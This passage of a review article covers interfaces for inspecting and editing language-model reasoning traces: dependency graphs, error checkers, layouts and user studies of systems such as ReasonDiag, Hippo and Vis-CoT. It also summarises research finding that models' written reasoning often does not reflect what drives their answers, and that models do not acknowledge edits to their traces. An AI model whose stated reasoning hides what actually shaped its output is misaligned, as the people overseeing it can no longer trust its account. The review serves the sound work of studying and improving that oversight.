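This worked better than giving the checker the whole solution so far. GPT-4o's average accuracy at classifying steps rose from 69% to 80% on grade-school problems. In naturally wrong solutions to those problems, it recognised 45% of accumulation errors, up from 13%. For smaller models, the gain came with more false alarms, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on fully correct solutions fell from 92% to 65%. All the checkers in these tests were models, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would benefit from the same arrows.

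ReasonDiag also uses the graph to rank steps by two measures, so that users can hide the less important ones. PageRank, originally devised to rank web pages by the links between them, gives a high rank to steps that many others rely on. R-Depth ranks steps by their contribution to the final answer.

A simple version of PageRank gives every step 1 point, plus 85% of the points of each step that relies on it, shared equally among that step's premises. With the question left out of the graph, the tile steps score as follows:

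| Steps | PageRank points | Arrows to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2.52 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.85 | No path |
| 2 and 4 | 1.79 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.00 | No path |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last column is a simple stand-in for R-Depth. Both rankings give step 4, which contains a wrong division, the same score as step 2, which is sound. They measure a step's position in the argument, and the division error doesn't change that position.

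### Steps that the answer does not use

Step 7 contains the correct area but ranks even lower. No later step relies on it, so it shares the lowest PageRank score and has no path to the answer. A display that showed only the ancestors of step 8 would keep steps 1 to 5 and remove steps 6 and 7. The reader would see a short argument for 60 square feet without the conflicting result.

There is still a good case for hiding unused steps, because a reader checking whether an answer is well supported could skip many mistakes that don't affect it. Lee and colleagues had a model judge which steps in their mathematics and science traces were faulty, then followed the links forward from each fault. They found that 79.6% of the faulty steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer, mostly because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer,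 and only 14.4% led to a wrong one.

The 79.6% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Lee and colleagues drew the links automatically, and any missed link can make a connected fault look unused. Hiding an abandoned branch removes its faulty steps, which can't have affected the answer, but it also removes its sound steps, which can show that the answer is wrong.

When a model in Lee and colleagues' sample explicitly contradicted or corrected one of its earlier steps, 84% of the corrections were right, compared with 64% of the original steps. The corrections were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). It may therefore be fairly unusual for a model to discard a correct result, as in the tile trace. If two branches disagree, a reader has good reason to look at the later one.

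PARC has only one type of link, from premise to conclusion. Adding a second type would solve most of the problem. In Lee and colleagues' scheme, an "attack" link runs from a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. Such a link from step 5 to step 7 would keep the tile count on the screen, next to the result it contradicts.

In one of Chen and colleagues' case studies, a PhD student in machine learning examined a real trace with an unused branch. The question, from their demonstration page, was how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The student noticed that the final answer rested on surprisingly few steps. Filtering by PageRank brought up a prominent section that listed other players but had no path to the answer. The branch about one of them, Roy White, stopped abruptly. The model had collected facts about White but never made the comparison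 required to answer the question. A view showing only the steps the answer depended on would have hidden this branch.

The same participant found another problem by following the arrows that did lead to the answer. The model first hedged a statistic with phrases such as "I recall" and "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the number as fact, with no new evidence. Someone reading only those steps would not have known how uncertain the number was.

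### ReasonDiag's fault marks

ReasonDiag's automatic checker sends checkable claims to Loki, an open-source fact-checking tool that searches the web for evidence. If the sources conflict or Loki finds no evidence, the system marks the step as a factual error. To check logic, a language model translates a step and its premises into logical formulas. Z3, a program that tests whether such formulas can all be true together, then looks for a contradiction. Even a small leap in reasoning or an unstated assumption can lead the system to mark an error.

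The system marks faulty steps in red and draws red arcs from them to the later steps they affect. A step that seems correct but has a faulty ancestor gets a red outline. In another case study, a mathematics student used these marks to check a 97-step trace about a subtraction puzzle. The student clicked on the final answer, which had a red outline, followed the red path back, and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

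In Chen and colleagues' own tests, most of the steps that ReasonDiag marked as faulty were not. They compared its checker with GPT-5 given a plain prompt to check each sentence for an error, and scored both against human annotators' judgments on 13 traces. Here, precision is the share of marked steps that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty steps that are marked.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
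|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| Plain GPT-5 prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |

Averaged over the 13 traces, about seven in ten of ReasonDiag's marks are false alarms. It catches more of the real faults than the plain prompt, but its F1 score is lower. Chen and colleagues favoured recall, reasoning that an unmarked fault sends the user back to searching the whole trace, while a false alarm adds only one step to check.

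False alarms also spread along the arrows. Of all the false alarms, 44.48% were on steps marked because they relied on an earlier step that the checker had wrongly marked. In one trace of 150 checkable statements, the checker marked unbroken runs of 18 and 98 steps. The run of 18 began with the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (numbers of the form 1 + 2 + … + *n*). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, which is 21 − 6. Loki had found a related but different claim and treated it as a refutation.

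ReasonDiag had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.08 on that trace. A checker that marks most of a trace will catch nearly every fault in it, so some of the recall in the table comes from marking too much.

Chen and colleagues argue that clustered false alarms are less of a burden than scattered ones. A user can follow a run of red marks back to its source, check that one statement, and dismiss the whole run if the statement is sound. This is reasonable, and following the arrows probably does save time, but the user must be able to judge the statement at the source. Someone who doesn't know about triangular numbers might follow the arrows correctly to a true statement and conclude that it caused the error.

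Missing arrows can mislead a user in the opposite direction. Suppose ReasonDiag marks step 4 of the tile trace but misses the link from step 4 to step 5. The final answer then has no red outline, and step 4 looks like a mistake in a line of reasoning the model abandoned. Most mistakes in long traces are of that kind, so the user would have little reason to be suspicious.

### Drawn links and real influence

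An arrow from step 4 to step 5 means that the multiplication in step 5 needs the 12 from step 4, but it doesn't show that step 4 caused the model to write step 5. The model might have written the same thing without step 4, or written it because of another sentence that looks unimportant.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's influence by experiment. They had the model continue a trace 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They then compared the distributions of final answers in the two sets, which differ if the sentence matters.

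By this measure, sentences that set a plan or express doubt had more influence than those that recall facts or carry out calculations, probably because a decision to convert the sides to feet largely settles the calculations that follow. ReasonDiag's premise links connect only steps that make a checkable claim, which leaves out most plans. Separate grey arcs connect expressions of doubt to the steps they refer to. The premise graph may therefore lack some of the sentences that most influenced the trace. This is less of a problem for someone looking for false statements, because even a bad plan is rarely a false statement.

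One of Bogdan and colleagues' examples, which resembles the tile trace but ends better, asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20 bits. In sentence 13, it starts converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the right answer rises sharply. It gets 419,430, calculates that this needs 19 bits, identifies the conflict with 20, rechecks its work, and concludes that the leading zero does not count.

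The researchers used another method to find links between particular sentences in this trace. They blocked the model from attending to one sentence and measured how much its predictions for each later sentence changed. The strongest links joined the decision to recheck the 20-bit answer, the discovery of the conflict, and the explanation, much as a reader would probably have linked them.

Such agreement does not seem typical. Lee and colleagues used the blocking method's scores to predict the links in their own graphs, for one model's traces on competition mathematics. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours. Some of the mismatch could be measurement error. Lee and colleagues' links are imperfect, and Bogdan and colleagues' two methods agree only modestly with each other (average rank correlation 0.20). Blocking a sentence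 also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in its training.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also finds that many steps look like reasoning but have no causal effect on the final answer. Only a small subset does have an effect, and the two kinds are often mixed in the same passage. The paper describes its measure as approximate and focuses mainly on mathematics.

A display could show the measured influence of sentences instead of their premises. Bogdan and colleagues offer a tool that does this, drawing more important sentences as larger circles and causal effects as dashed lines. But measuring influence with 100 continuations per sentence takes more than 14,000 continuations for an average 144-sentence trace, which is too many for everyday use.

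Readers cannot easily make up for this by judging influence themselves. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 people with university degrees on 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed part of a trace from DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-32B on a grade-school mathematics problem, with one target sentence and four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick which of the four was the one whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the target. As a hint, they saw the beginning of the sentence the model would write instead.

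Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. A technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. The most popular answer to each question was right about 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen's, so the difficulty depends partly on the model.

One question is about James, who runs 60-metre sprints, and its target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though most people would take the source to be another option, which restates the problem and includes the 60 metres.

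Deleting one sentence at a time understates the influence of any information that appears twice, and reasoning traces often repeat themselves. In the example, the length of a sprint is also in the original problem, so the model can still find it after the researchers delete the restatement. Low scores on this test suggest that people are poor at telling which sentences influenced the model's next one, but they don't show that people misunderstand the argument in a trace.

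Levy and colleagues showed participants sentences without arrows. A premise graph probably would not have helped with the sprint question, because it would have linked the target to the restatement, which is the wrong option.

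## Arranging the structure on a screen

A dependency graph of the eight-step tile trace would fit on a phone, but a graph of a 456-step competition-mathematics trace, with hundreds of links, would be hard to read even on a large monitor. A designer therefore has to decide what to shrink and what to hide. Much of what designers know about these choices comes from small trials and participants' comments.

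### Node-link diagrams

iGraph, one of the displays that Zhou and colleagues built, is a node-link diagram that runs from left to right. Each box holds a given fact, an intermediate value or the final result, and each line stands for an operation. In the tile trace, a line for "divide by 12" would join a box containing 120 inches to one containing 12 feet. A reader can see which numbers go into the final area and check each operation against the values at its two ends.

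Zhou's problems took only four to seven steps, so the diagrams had few lines that could cross. Felder and colleagues had less success with their node-link prototype of ReTrace. They dropped it because readers of dense traces had to search the canvas for the next box and follow crossing lines, and the team saw no advantage over a layout that reads from top to bottom or left to right. The prototype's boxes stood for phases and subphases of the trace, so the result may not apply to arrows between individual premises and conclusions.

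Those arrows can also be hard to follow, though. ReasonDiag draws them between circles that each stand for a single step, and a common complaint among the 16 people Chen and colleagues interviewed was that dense links made the display too complex. One said that with many crossing lines it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which". Hovering over a circle helps by highlighting only the steps connected to it, with solid lines to its premises and dashed lines to the steps that rely on it, but the user has to know which circle to hover over.

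### Arcs and timelines

ReasonDiag also has an overview that keeps the steps in order along a horizontal line, so the next step is always easy to find. Each step is a small circle with a letter for its type. Red arcs run forward from faulty steps above the line, and grey arcs run back from expressions of doubt below it. A long red arc means that a fault had effects much later in the trace.

This layout can reveal patterns that are hard to see in plain text. The mathematics student who used ReasonDiag to check a 97-step subtraction trace saw that some faulty steps had no long red arcs, but had grey arcs leading back to them from expressions of doubt shortly afterwards. This suggested that the model had detected its mistakes and tried to fix them. The student opened those passages and found the model revising earlier digits.

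An arc diagram has almost no room for words. On a line 1,500 pixels wide, 154 steps get just under 10 pixels each, and 456 steps get just over 3. Filters by step type and importance can reduce the number of steps shown, but they can also hide the faulty one. Chen's interviewees rated the overview 6.19 out of 7 for showing the mix of step types but only 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread, the lowest of their 13 ratings. It seems easier to see how many steps there are of each type than to follow arcs.

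ReTrace's timeline is simpler. It shows each phase of the reasoning as a coloured section of a horizontal bar, with a length proportional to the number of steps in that phase. A line leads up from each section to a box with a one-sentence summary. Clicking the box opens the subphases and divides the bar to match. One expert liked seeing at a glance how much of the trace each kind of reasoning took up.

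### Nested blocks

Felder and colleagues' other design fills the screen with four coloured blocks, one for each phase. Each block shows a one-sentence summary, a label, the number of subphases and the range of steps it covers. Clicking a block enlarges it, rearranges the others around it, and reveals smaller blocks for its subphases, which open to show the original text. This makes the hierarchy clear, and one expert found the top-to-bottom order intuitive.

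The blocks start out the same size however many steps they contain, which the designers say may bias readers' sense of what matters. The blocks also make the exact order of the reasoning harder to reconstruct. The timeline has neither problem, but it obscures the hierarchy, and a long phase can make a short one so small that readers overlook it or struggle to click on it.

In one trace from Felder's main study, the model was asked how many years passed between the end of a truce in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422. Checking and refinement took up 88.3% of the steps. The block layout gives that phase about a quarter of the screen, so the reader has to look at a separate bar chart to see the real proportions. On a timeline 1,000 pixels wide, the other three phases share 117 pixels. These include the initial solution, where the model first does the subtraction and where an error in it would first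 appear.

### One step at a time

Zhou and colleagues' iCoT has buttons for moving forward and back through the steps. The problem and a short list of its key numbers stay in a panel on the left. For the tile trace, "120 / 12 = 12" would appear without the other steps, so the reader could focus on it. A reader who clicks through to the end will also have had every step on the screen at some point, which isn't true of a display with closed sections.

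The drawback is that readers have to remember earlier steps. When step 7 gives an area of 50 square feet, the 60 from step 5 is no longer on the screen. The list on the left contains only the numbers given in the problem, not the values the model has calculated.

A third display from the same team, interactive program-of-thought (iPoT), addresses this by showing the solution as lines of simple code beside a panel of variables. The panel updates as the reader moves through the code, so the wrong length of 12 feet would stay in view. However, readers have to follow code, which Zhou and colleagues think took some participants extra effort.

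When asked whether showing one step at a time made the explanation clearer, 97% of participants gave a neutral or positive answer for iGraph, 82% for iCoT and 57% for iPoT. iPoT's low score is hard to interpret because, unlike the other two displays, its code panel doesn't reveal the steps one at a time.

Playback also becomes slow with long traces. At five seconds a step, a trace of 154 steps takes about 13 minutes to click through.

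### An outline beside the original text

ReasonDiag puts section summaries in a column, indented to show nesting. The circles for each section's steps are in a row to the right. The full trace has its own panel, where the reader can list the steps individually or group them by section. The outline and the text are linked, so the reader can compare a summary with the model's own words without closing either.

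This is probably the safest arrangement for checking, but it takes up a lot of screen space and divides readers' attention. Readers may still be tempted to read only the outline.

Keeping the question in view also helps. If a model miscopies a number from the question and then calculates correctly, every later step will look fine unless the reader checks the question again. Zhou's three interactive displays all keep the question on the left, and between 74% and 85% of their users were neutral or positive about this.

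### How much text to put in a box

Wang and colleagues ran a co-design study before building Graphionale, their argument-map tool. The ten participants were graduate students, research scientists and a software engineer, and all of them used language models daily. Each read explanations of two common-sense questions, first as text and then as a diagram with a full statement in every box, and sketched how they would prefer the reasoning to look.

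Participants felt that many of the boxes were like "reading the text again". One said the diagram hadn't really helped because there was still a lot to read. The lines confused people when nothing showed whether they meant support or rejection. One participant complained about having to keep dragging the diagram around, and another proposed a limit of three to four layers with three to five boxes in each.

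That limit allows between 9 and 20 boxes. To fit into 20 boxes, a trace of 154 steps would need about eight steps per box, and a trace of 456 steps would need about 23. A diagram that people find comfortable can therefore only summarize a long trace, and a summary leaves out details like the division in step 4 of the tile trace.

Participants also wanted the diagram to follow their own way of choosing an answer, which was to rule out the bad options and compare the rest. That order makes sense for someone making a decision, but someone checking how the model reached its answer may need to see the order the model followed, even if it is awkward.

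Wang and colleagues' Graphionale compresses each statement into a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "5am–6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty". If a statement doesn't fit this pattern, its box gets a short label instead. Hovering over a box shows the full text. Colour and line style distinguish support from objection, and users can open or close branches one at a time or all at once.

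Compressing a step can remove the evidence a reader needs to check it. Step 4 of the tile trace might become "length", "equals" and "12 feet", which keeps the result but omits the division. A reader would have to hover over the box to check the division.

Two people checked 180 of Graphionale's diagrams and found no compressed box that was inconsistent with its full text. They had refined the prompts in response to earlier problems, so this result applies to the final version on the puzzles it was tuned for. A box can also be consistent with its full text but omit the part that contains a mistake.

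Even with these limits, 17.5% of the people who used the diagrams for verbal puzzles in the main study complained about complicated branching. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding boxes helps up to a point and then does harm. That seems likely, but they did not compare diagrams of different sizes, so the best number of boxes is unknown.

### Progressive disclosure

Closed sections and hover text are both forms of progressive disclosure, which shows a summary first and the detail only when the user asks for it. ReTrace relies on it most. Graphionale's users rated progressive disclosure 5.66 out of 7 for helpfulness, the highest of the four design features they were asked about, although the lowest was 5.39.

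*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) made an early case for the approach in intelligent systems. In the first study, users expected a system to perform better if it gave more detailed, incremental feedback, but they changed their minds after trying it. Their comments suggested that the feedback distracted them and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about how the system worked. The second study suggested that people may benefit from feedback that is simplified at first, hiding possible errors while they work out how the system behaves.

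Hiding errors may be sensible when someone is learning to use a system, but someone checking an answer needs to find them. A reader will see a fault inside a closed section only if they open that section, and the summary may give them no reason to.

A made-up example shows what is at stake. Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of noticing a certain fault in plain text, and an 80% chance once the right section is open, because there is less to read. If *p* is the chance that the reader opens that section, the closed display is better only if

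0.8 × *p* > 0.5

so *p* has to be more than 62.5%. In ReTrace, the reader must open a phase and then a subphase. If the chance of choosing correctly is 75% each time, *p* is about 56% and the chance of noticing the fault is 45%, which is worse than plain text.

Whether branches start open or closed probably matters, since many people leave a display as they find it. Hippo starts with every branch open, and few participants in the study by Pang and colleagues ever closed one. Those who left branches open while the tree was growing said they wanted to keep all the reasoning in view. One participant suggested showing the broad topics first instead and letting users open the ones they want. A financial analyst who later used Hippo to think through a company acquisition closed every branch as it appeared, to keep the tree manageable.

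Hippo can't easily show the broad topics first, because it builds the tree in the order the model wrote the trace, finishing one topic before starting the next. A complete overview is available only at the end.

A display can reduce the risk by showing warnings on the outside of closed sections. ReasonDiag comes close to this by keeping a coloured circle for each step next to the section summary, so the user can see a red one before reading any text. However, the warnings depend on the checker's accuracy, and most of the steps ReasonDiag marks are not faulty.

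### Choosing a layout

The table lists a suggested layout for each situation, with rough cut-offs. Ten steps is slightly more than the longest solutions that Zhou and colleagues tested, and Chen and colleagues describe clutter in traces of more than 100 steps. None of these teams compared layouts at a range of lengths.

| Trace or task | For an overview | For finding a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation of up to about 10 steps | Left-to-right node-link diagram | The same diagram with all values visible, or one step at a time |
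| Trace of about 10 to 100 steps | Nested blocks, or a timeline if order and proportions matter | Outline beside the full text, with links only for the selected step |
| Trace of more than 100 steps | Outline with section summaries | Arc diagram to choose a passage, then the full text |
| Reasons for and against several options | Argument map of up to about 20 boxes | The same map with the full statements open |
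| Personal advice or open-ended exploration | Tree of topics | Full text, with the tree as an index |

The recommendation for short calculations has the most support, because Zhou's participants found errors more accurately with iGraph than with plain text. The other recommendations are based mainly on designers' reasoning and users' comments. Pang and colleagues suggest that simple, low-stakes questions may not need a tree or any other display of the reasoning. For questions about pictures, Wang's participants asked for highlighting on the picture itself, which none of these layouts provides.

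Many people will start with an overview and only later decide to check the answer, so they need a way to open everything at once. Graphionale has a control that opens all the branches, though the full statements still appear only on hover. ReTrace limits how many sections can be open at the same time, a change that Felder and colleagues made after the expert trial.

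## Letting users edit, prune and regenerate the reasoning

A reader who spots the wrong division in step 4 of the tile trace can tell the model about it in a follow-up message. Some prototypes let the reader change "12 feet" to "10 feet" directly in the trace, and the model then answers again from the corrected text. This helps only if the reader finds the error and the model takes the change into account.

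### How an edit reaches the model

In Hippo, the topic-tree system that Pang and colleagues built, an edit takes this route:

1. DeepSeek-R1 writes a trace, and GPT-4o arranges it as a tree of topics.
2. GPT-4o also marks passages where the user's circumstances or preferences matter, such as a remark about the budget for a trip. The tree stops growing at each of these, and the user can answer the question or skip it.
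3. At any node, the user can rewrite the text, delete the node or its whole branch, regenerate it, or add a new branch with a prompt.
4. Hippo puts the edited text back in the place where the model's own thinking normally goes, after the original question and with no extra instructions.
5. DeepSeek-R1 writes a new answer.

An early prototype paused at every node, which required too much attention. The later version pauses only where GPT-4o flags a need, and it skips questions that closely resemble earlier ones.

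Pang and colleagues do not describe a mechanism for updating the rest of the tree after an edit. If a user changed step 4 of the tile trace to 10 feet and did nothing else, step 5 would still multiply 5 by 12, and step 8 would still give 60 as the answer.

Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), in *Vis-CoT*, describe a system that avoids this problem. It draws the trace as a graph and offers three operations. Flagging marks a step as wrong and keeps it on the screen, but the system leaves its text out of later prompts. Pruning removes a step and everything that follows from it. Grafting attaches a step written by the user to a sound earlier step, called the parent. The system then builds a new prompt,

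prompt = valid steps from the start to the parent + the user's new step

and asks the model to continue from there. A user could prune step 4 of the tile trace and graft "120 / 12 = 10 feet" onto step 3, and the model would have to do the multiplication again.

Pruning can remove too much, though. For an ordinary trace, Vis-CoT links each step to the next, so pruning step 4 would also delete the tile count in steps 6 and 7, which contains the correct area. With a true dependency graph, it would delete only steps 4, 5 and 8.

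*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user revise the trace like a document with tracked changes. The software emphasises the edited passage, removes most of the text after it, and hides the numbers in the text before it. A second model condenses the result, and the original model receives it with the question in a new session. The team added these steps because a model given a lightly edited version of its old trace may repeat the same wrong ending.

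| System | Steps after the edit | How the model receives the edit | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | Stay unless the user changes them | As its own thinking | A new answer |
| Vis-CoT | Go when the user prunes | As reasoning to continue | New steps and an answer |
| Deep Interaction | Software removes most of them | As guidance beside the question | A new solution |

### The Hippo study

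Pang and colleagues tested Hippo with 16 people aged 19 to 40, recruited through participants' contacts. All used chatbots more than once a week, but 11 rarely or never read the reasoning. Each participant used Hippo for one everyday dilemma and a baseline system for another, and the researchers balanced the combinations. One dilemma was about parents who can no longer manage their money but resent any help, and the other was about a friend who keeps eating the participant's food.

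The baseline showed the trace as plain text that participants could also edit, which made it a tougher comparison than read-only text would have been. After using each system, participants rated nine statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement about | Baseline | Hippo | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
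| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Future use | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The first five differences are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. However, running nine tests makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance, and Pang and colleagues mention no correction for this. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0056. Only control and sense-making would pass.

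The other four results don't rule out an effect from Hippo. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention, so they could easily have missed a modest gain in satisfaction. The average for caution also hides individual changes, since seven participants became more cautious with Hippo and seven became less cautious. One of the latter had spent more time on the reasoning and therefore trusted the response to reflect the feedback.

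Besides displaying a tree, Hippo differed from the baseline by asking users questions, and all 16 participants answered them. When not asked a question, they rarely edited the tree while it was growing. In the baseline, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. The rest deleted text or changed nothing, and one said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Hippo's higher rating for control may therefore come largely from the questions. A plain-text display with the same questions would have tested this.

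The responses did reflect the answers people gave. After one participant wrote that the friend "tends to gaslight", the new response included advice on what to do if that happened. But frequent questions made one participant think less of the model. When a neuroscientist later tried Hippo on a question about memory, it paused where the model had written that it was "a bit fuzzy" on a mechanism. The model was missing a fact, and the system left the problem to a user who didn't want to deal with it.

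According to the paper's abstract, Hippo lets users "quickly identify and interrupt erroneous generations". The study can't establish this, because reasoning about a dilemma involving a friend has no known faulty step for users to find. None of the nine statements is about mistakes, so the evidence for the claim comes from interviews and related ratings, such as awareness of assumptions. One participant deleted several nodes as "just generic answers", a sensible use of the tool but a matter of preference. Pang and colleagues do not claim that feedback made the reasoning or the responses more accurate. Their paper dates from June 2025 and appears to have no later published version.

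### Vis-CoT's accuracy gains

Pather and colleagues did measure accuracy, using Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from 2023, on three kinds of problem: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps (StrategyQA), and 100 planning tasks they wrote themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. For StrategyQA and the planning tasks, an answer counted only if human judges also found the reasoning valid.

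| Condition | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.4 | 63.2 | 45.0 |
| Trace without editing | 74.8 | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Vis-CoT | 91.7 | 94.1 | 92.0 |

The gain of up to 24 percentage points reported in the abstract comes from the team's own planning tasks. On the two established benchmarks, the gains over an uneditable trace were 16.9 and 14.6 points.

The 24 participants came from a local university and had backgrounds in computer science or related fields. The researchers randomly assigned them to Vis-CoT or a control group. The paper doesn't report whether they knew the correct answers, but on GSM8K this may hardly matter, since most adults can solve grade-school problems. In one example, the model has to count the legs on a farm after some animals are bought and sold. It correctly gets 98 for the cows and chickens, but then adds two for the farmer. The user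 pruned the last two steps in under 15 seconds. Someone who can do the sum can keep pruning until the model reaches the same answer, so the score partly measures the user's arithmetic. On StrategyQA, participants also grafted in facts from their own knowledge. No group solved the problems without the model, so we can't tell how much the model contributed.

The comparison was also uneven. People in the control group could accept the trace or regenerate the entire solution, but they couldn't point out a mistake or supply a missing fact. Vis-CoT users could do both, and made 2.1 interventions per task on average. The paper doesn't report limiting both groups to the same number of attempts. A control group using a plain-text trace with the same editing tools, as in the Hippo study, would have separated the benefit of the graph from the benefit of intervening.

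The paper also doesn't give the number of problems per person, the group sizes or any margin of error. It says the team used the official test sets, and GSM8K's contains 1,319 problems. At the reported average of 285 seconds per task, one pass through them would take about 104 hours, so the participants may have worked on a sample. The paper also lists the wrong co-authors for a well-known study of whether written reasoning is faithful, which doesn't affect the results but suggests careless checking.

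Participants rated Vis-CoT 88.2 out of 100 for usability, against 65.5 for the uneditable trace, and their trust in its output was 4.6 out of 5, against 2.8. They were also faster with Vis-CoT, at 285 seconds against 411, which is plausible because removing one bad step takes less time than repeatedly regenerating a solution. The accuracy results are reasonable evidence that people can repair an older model's mistakes on fairly easy problems, but they provide very little evidence about whether the graph helped people find those mistakes.

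### Editing compared with typing a correction

Deep Interaction offers a fairer comparison, because its control condition also included corrections, given through ordinary dialogue. An automated corrector with access to the reference solution took the user's place, and both methods had the same number of rounds. On the team's 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions, 74.9% of solutions were correct within one round of editing, compared with 65.2% for dialogue. After four rounds, the figures were 86.7% and 80.4%. The gains on two other benchmarks were smaller, at 3 and 6 points after one round and 1 and 5 after four.

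These gains are well below those for Vis-CoT, as one would expect when the comparison condition also gets help. They also don't come from editing alone. Removing the processing of the edited text lowered the correction rate by 23%, and removing the model that condenses the text lowered it by 18%.

In a trial with 200 problems the model had failed, students corrected 172 within four rounds and the automated corrector 150, so the corrector seems a tolerable substitute for a capable person. But it had access to the solution, so the experiment doesn't test the hardest part of correction, which is noticing that something is wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits experts better than general users for this reason. They also ran a small user study in which editing was faster and more satisfying than dialogue, but they don't say how many people took part.

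Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, also used a conversational baseline, ChatGPT 5 Pro. Their 13 participants steered and repaired decisions better with the Criticality system, and gave better reasons for them. Criticality also retrieves evidence for each claim and labels it as supporting, neutral or contradictory, so here too the systems differed in more than their interface.

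### When an edit changes the answer

Correcting a step in a trace may not change the model's answer, because the trace may not record the computation behind that answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple test for this. If a model depends on its written steps, changing a step that should affect the solution should predictably change the output.

Editing a model's reasoning often changes its answers to open-ended questions. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein and the favourites on other lists appeared more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that it should leave the favourite out, and let the model continue. When the thought included a plausible reason, the favourite still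 appeared 7% and 14% of the time for two Qwen models, and 44% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, the model used in Hippo.

Results are more mixed for questions with a correct answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, replaced the conclusion of a trace with a different one. On graduate-level science questions, the final answers of six open models matched the new conclusion only 20% to 46% of the time. Models often abandoned the new conclusion when they could reason further, and usually followed it more closely when they had to answer at once. One small model followed a bluntly stated conclusion in 77% of cases when it answered immediately, but in 23% when it could explain itself first.

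That can be good, since these edits were deliberately misleading. But models also fail to act on good corrections. In the Deep Interaction experiments, where the corrector knew the solution, 28% to 37% of edits on the difficult questions failed to fix the targeted step, depending on the subject. With dialogue, the failure rate was 45% to 55%.

The wording of an edit may affect how a model responds to it. Xiong and colleagues also inserted misleading steps in the middle of traces. Models were more likely to respond consistently, either openly rejecting the step or changing the conclusion to match it, when the step read as a revision of earlier work. For one model, the rate of consistent responses rose from 46% to 63% on one type of change. An inserted step that begins "Wait, 120 / 12 is 10" might therefore work better than a number changed without comment, though nobody seems to have tested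 this with users' corrections.

The text that remains after an edit probably matters more. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models write a trace from a passage with a false fact, such as the wrong birthplace for the television host Jimmy Fallon, then gave them the correct passage before they answered. When the old trace was in the model's thinking and the model answered directly from it, it repeated the outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of cases. When the same trace appeared as ordinary text in a new request, before the correct passage, three models followed the passage 30 to 61 percentage points more often.

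In the two models the researchers tested this on, the last line of the trace had almost as much effect as the whole trace. This is a problem for Hippo's design, which returns the edited text to the model as its thinking and asks for an answer. If a user corrects step 4 of the tile trace but leaves "the answer is 60" at the end, the model may well still answer 60. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment used short factual questions and changed the evidence, whereas a Hippo user changes the trace.

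In a test with one model, telling it to check the trace against the evidence didn't help. Its answers followed the old trace 74% of the time with this instruction and 72% without it. Having the model reason again from the evidence, with the old trace as notes that might be wrong, cut this to 4% but roughly doubled the text. For a calculation, an editor should probably delete everything that depends on the changed step and have the model work it out again, as Vis-CoT does after a graft.

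If a user deletes a step, the model may write it again as it continues reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that important planning statements are hard to remove for this reason, although removing them successfully has a large effect. They also found that hand-written edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, which means having the model write the passage again and choosing a version with the desired property. Hippo's regenerate button is a simple form of resampling. The inserted thoughts in Hao and colleagues' study were explicit orders, which may be why they worked better than other hand-written edits.

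A model that follows corrections can also follow wrong ones. In a physics example from *Deep Interaction*, the model has to compare two power sources using a graph of voltage against current. It correctly states that a steeper line means a higher internal resistance, but appears to misread which line is steeper. It then receives false feedback, through dialogue, that a steeper line means a lower resistance. The model adopts this claim and the two mistakes cancel out, so the correction looks successful to anyone who checks only the answer.

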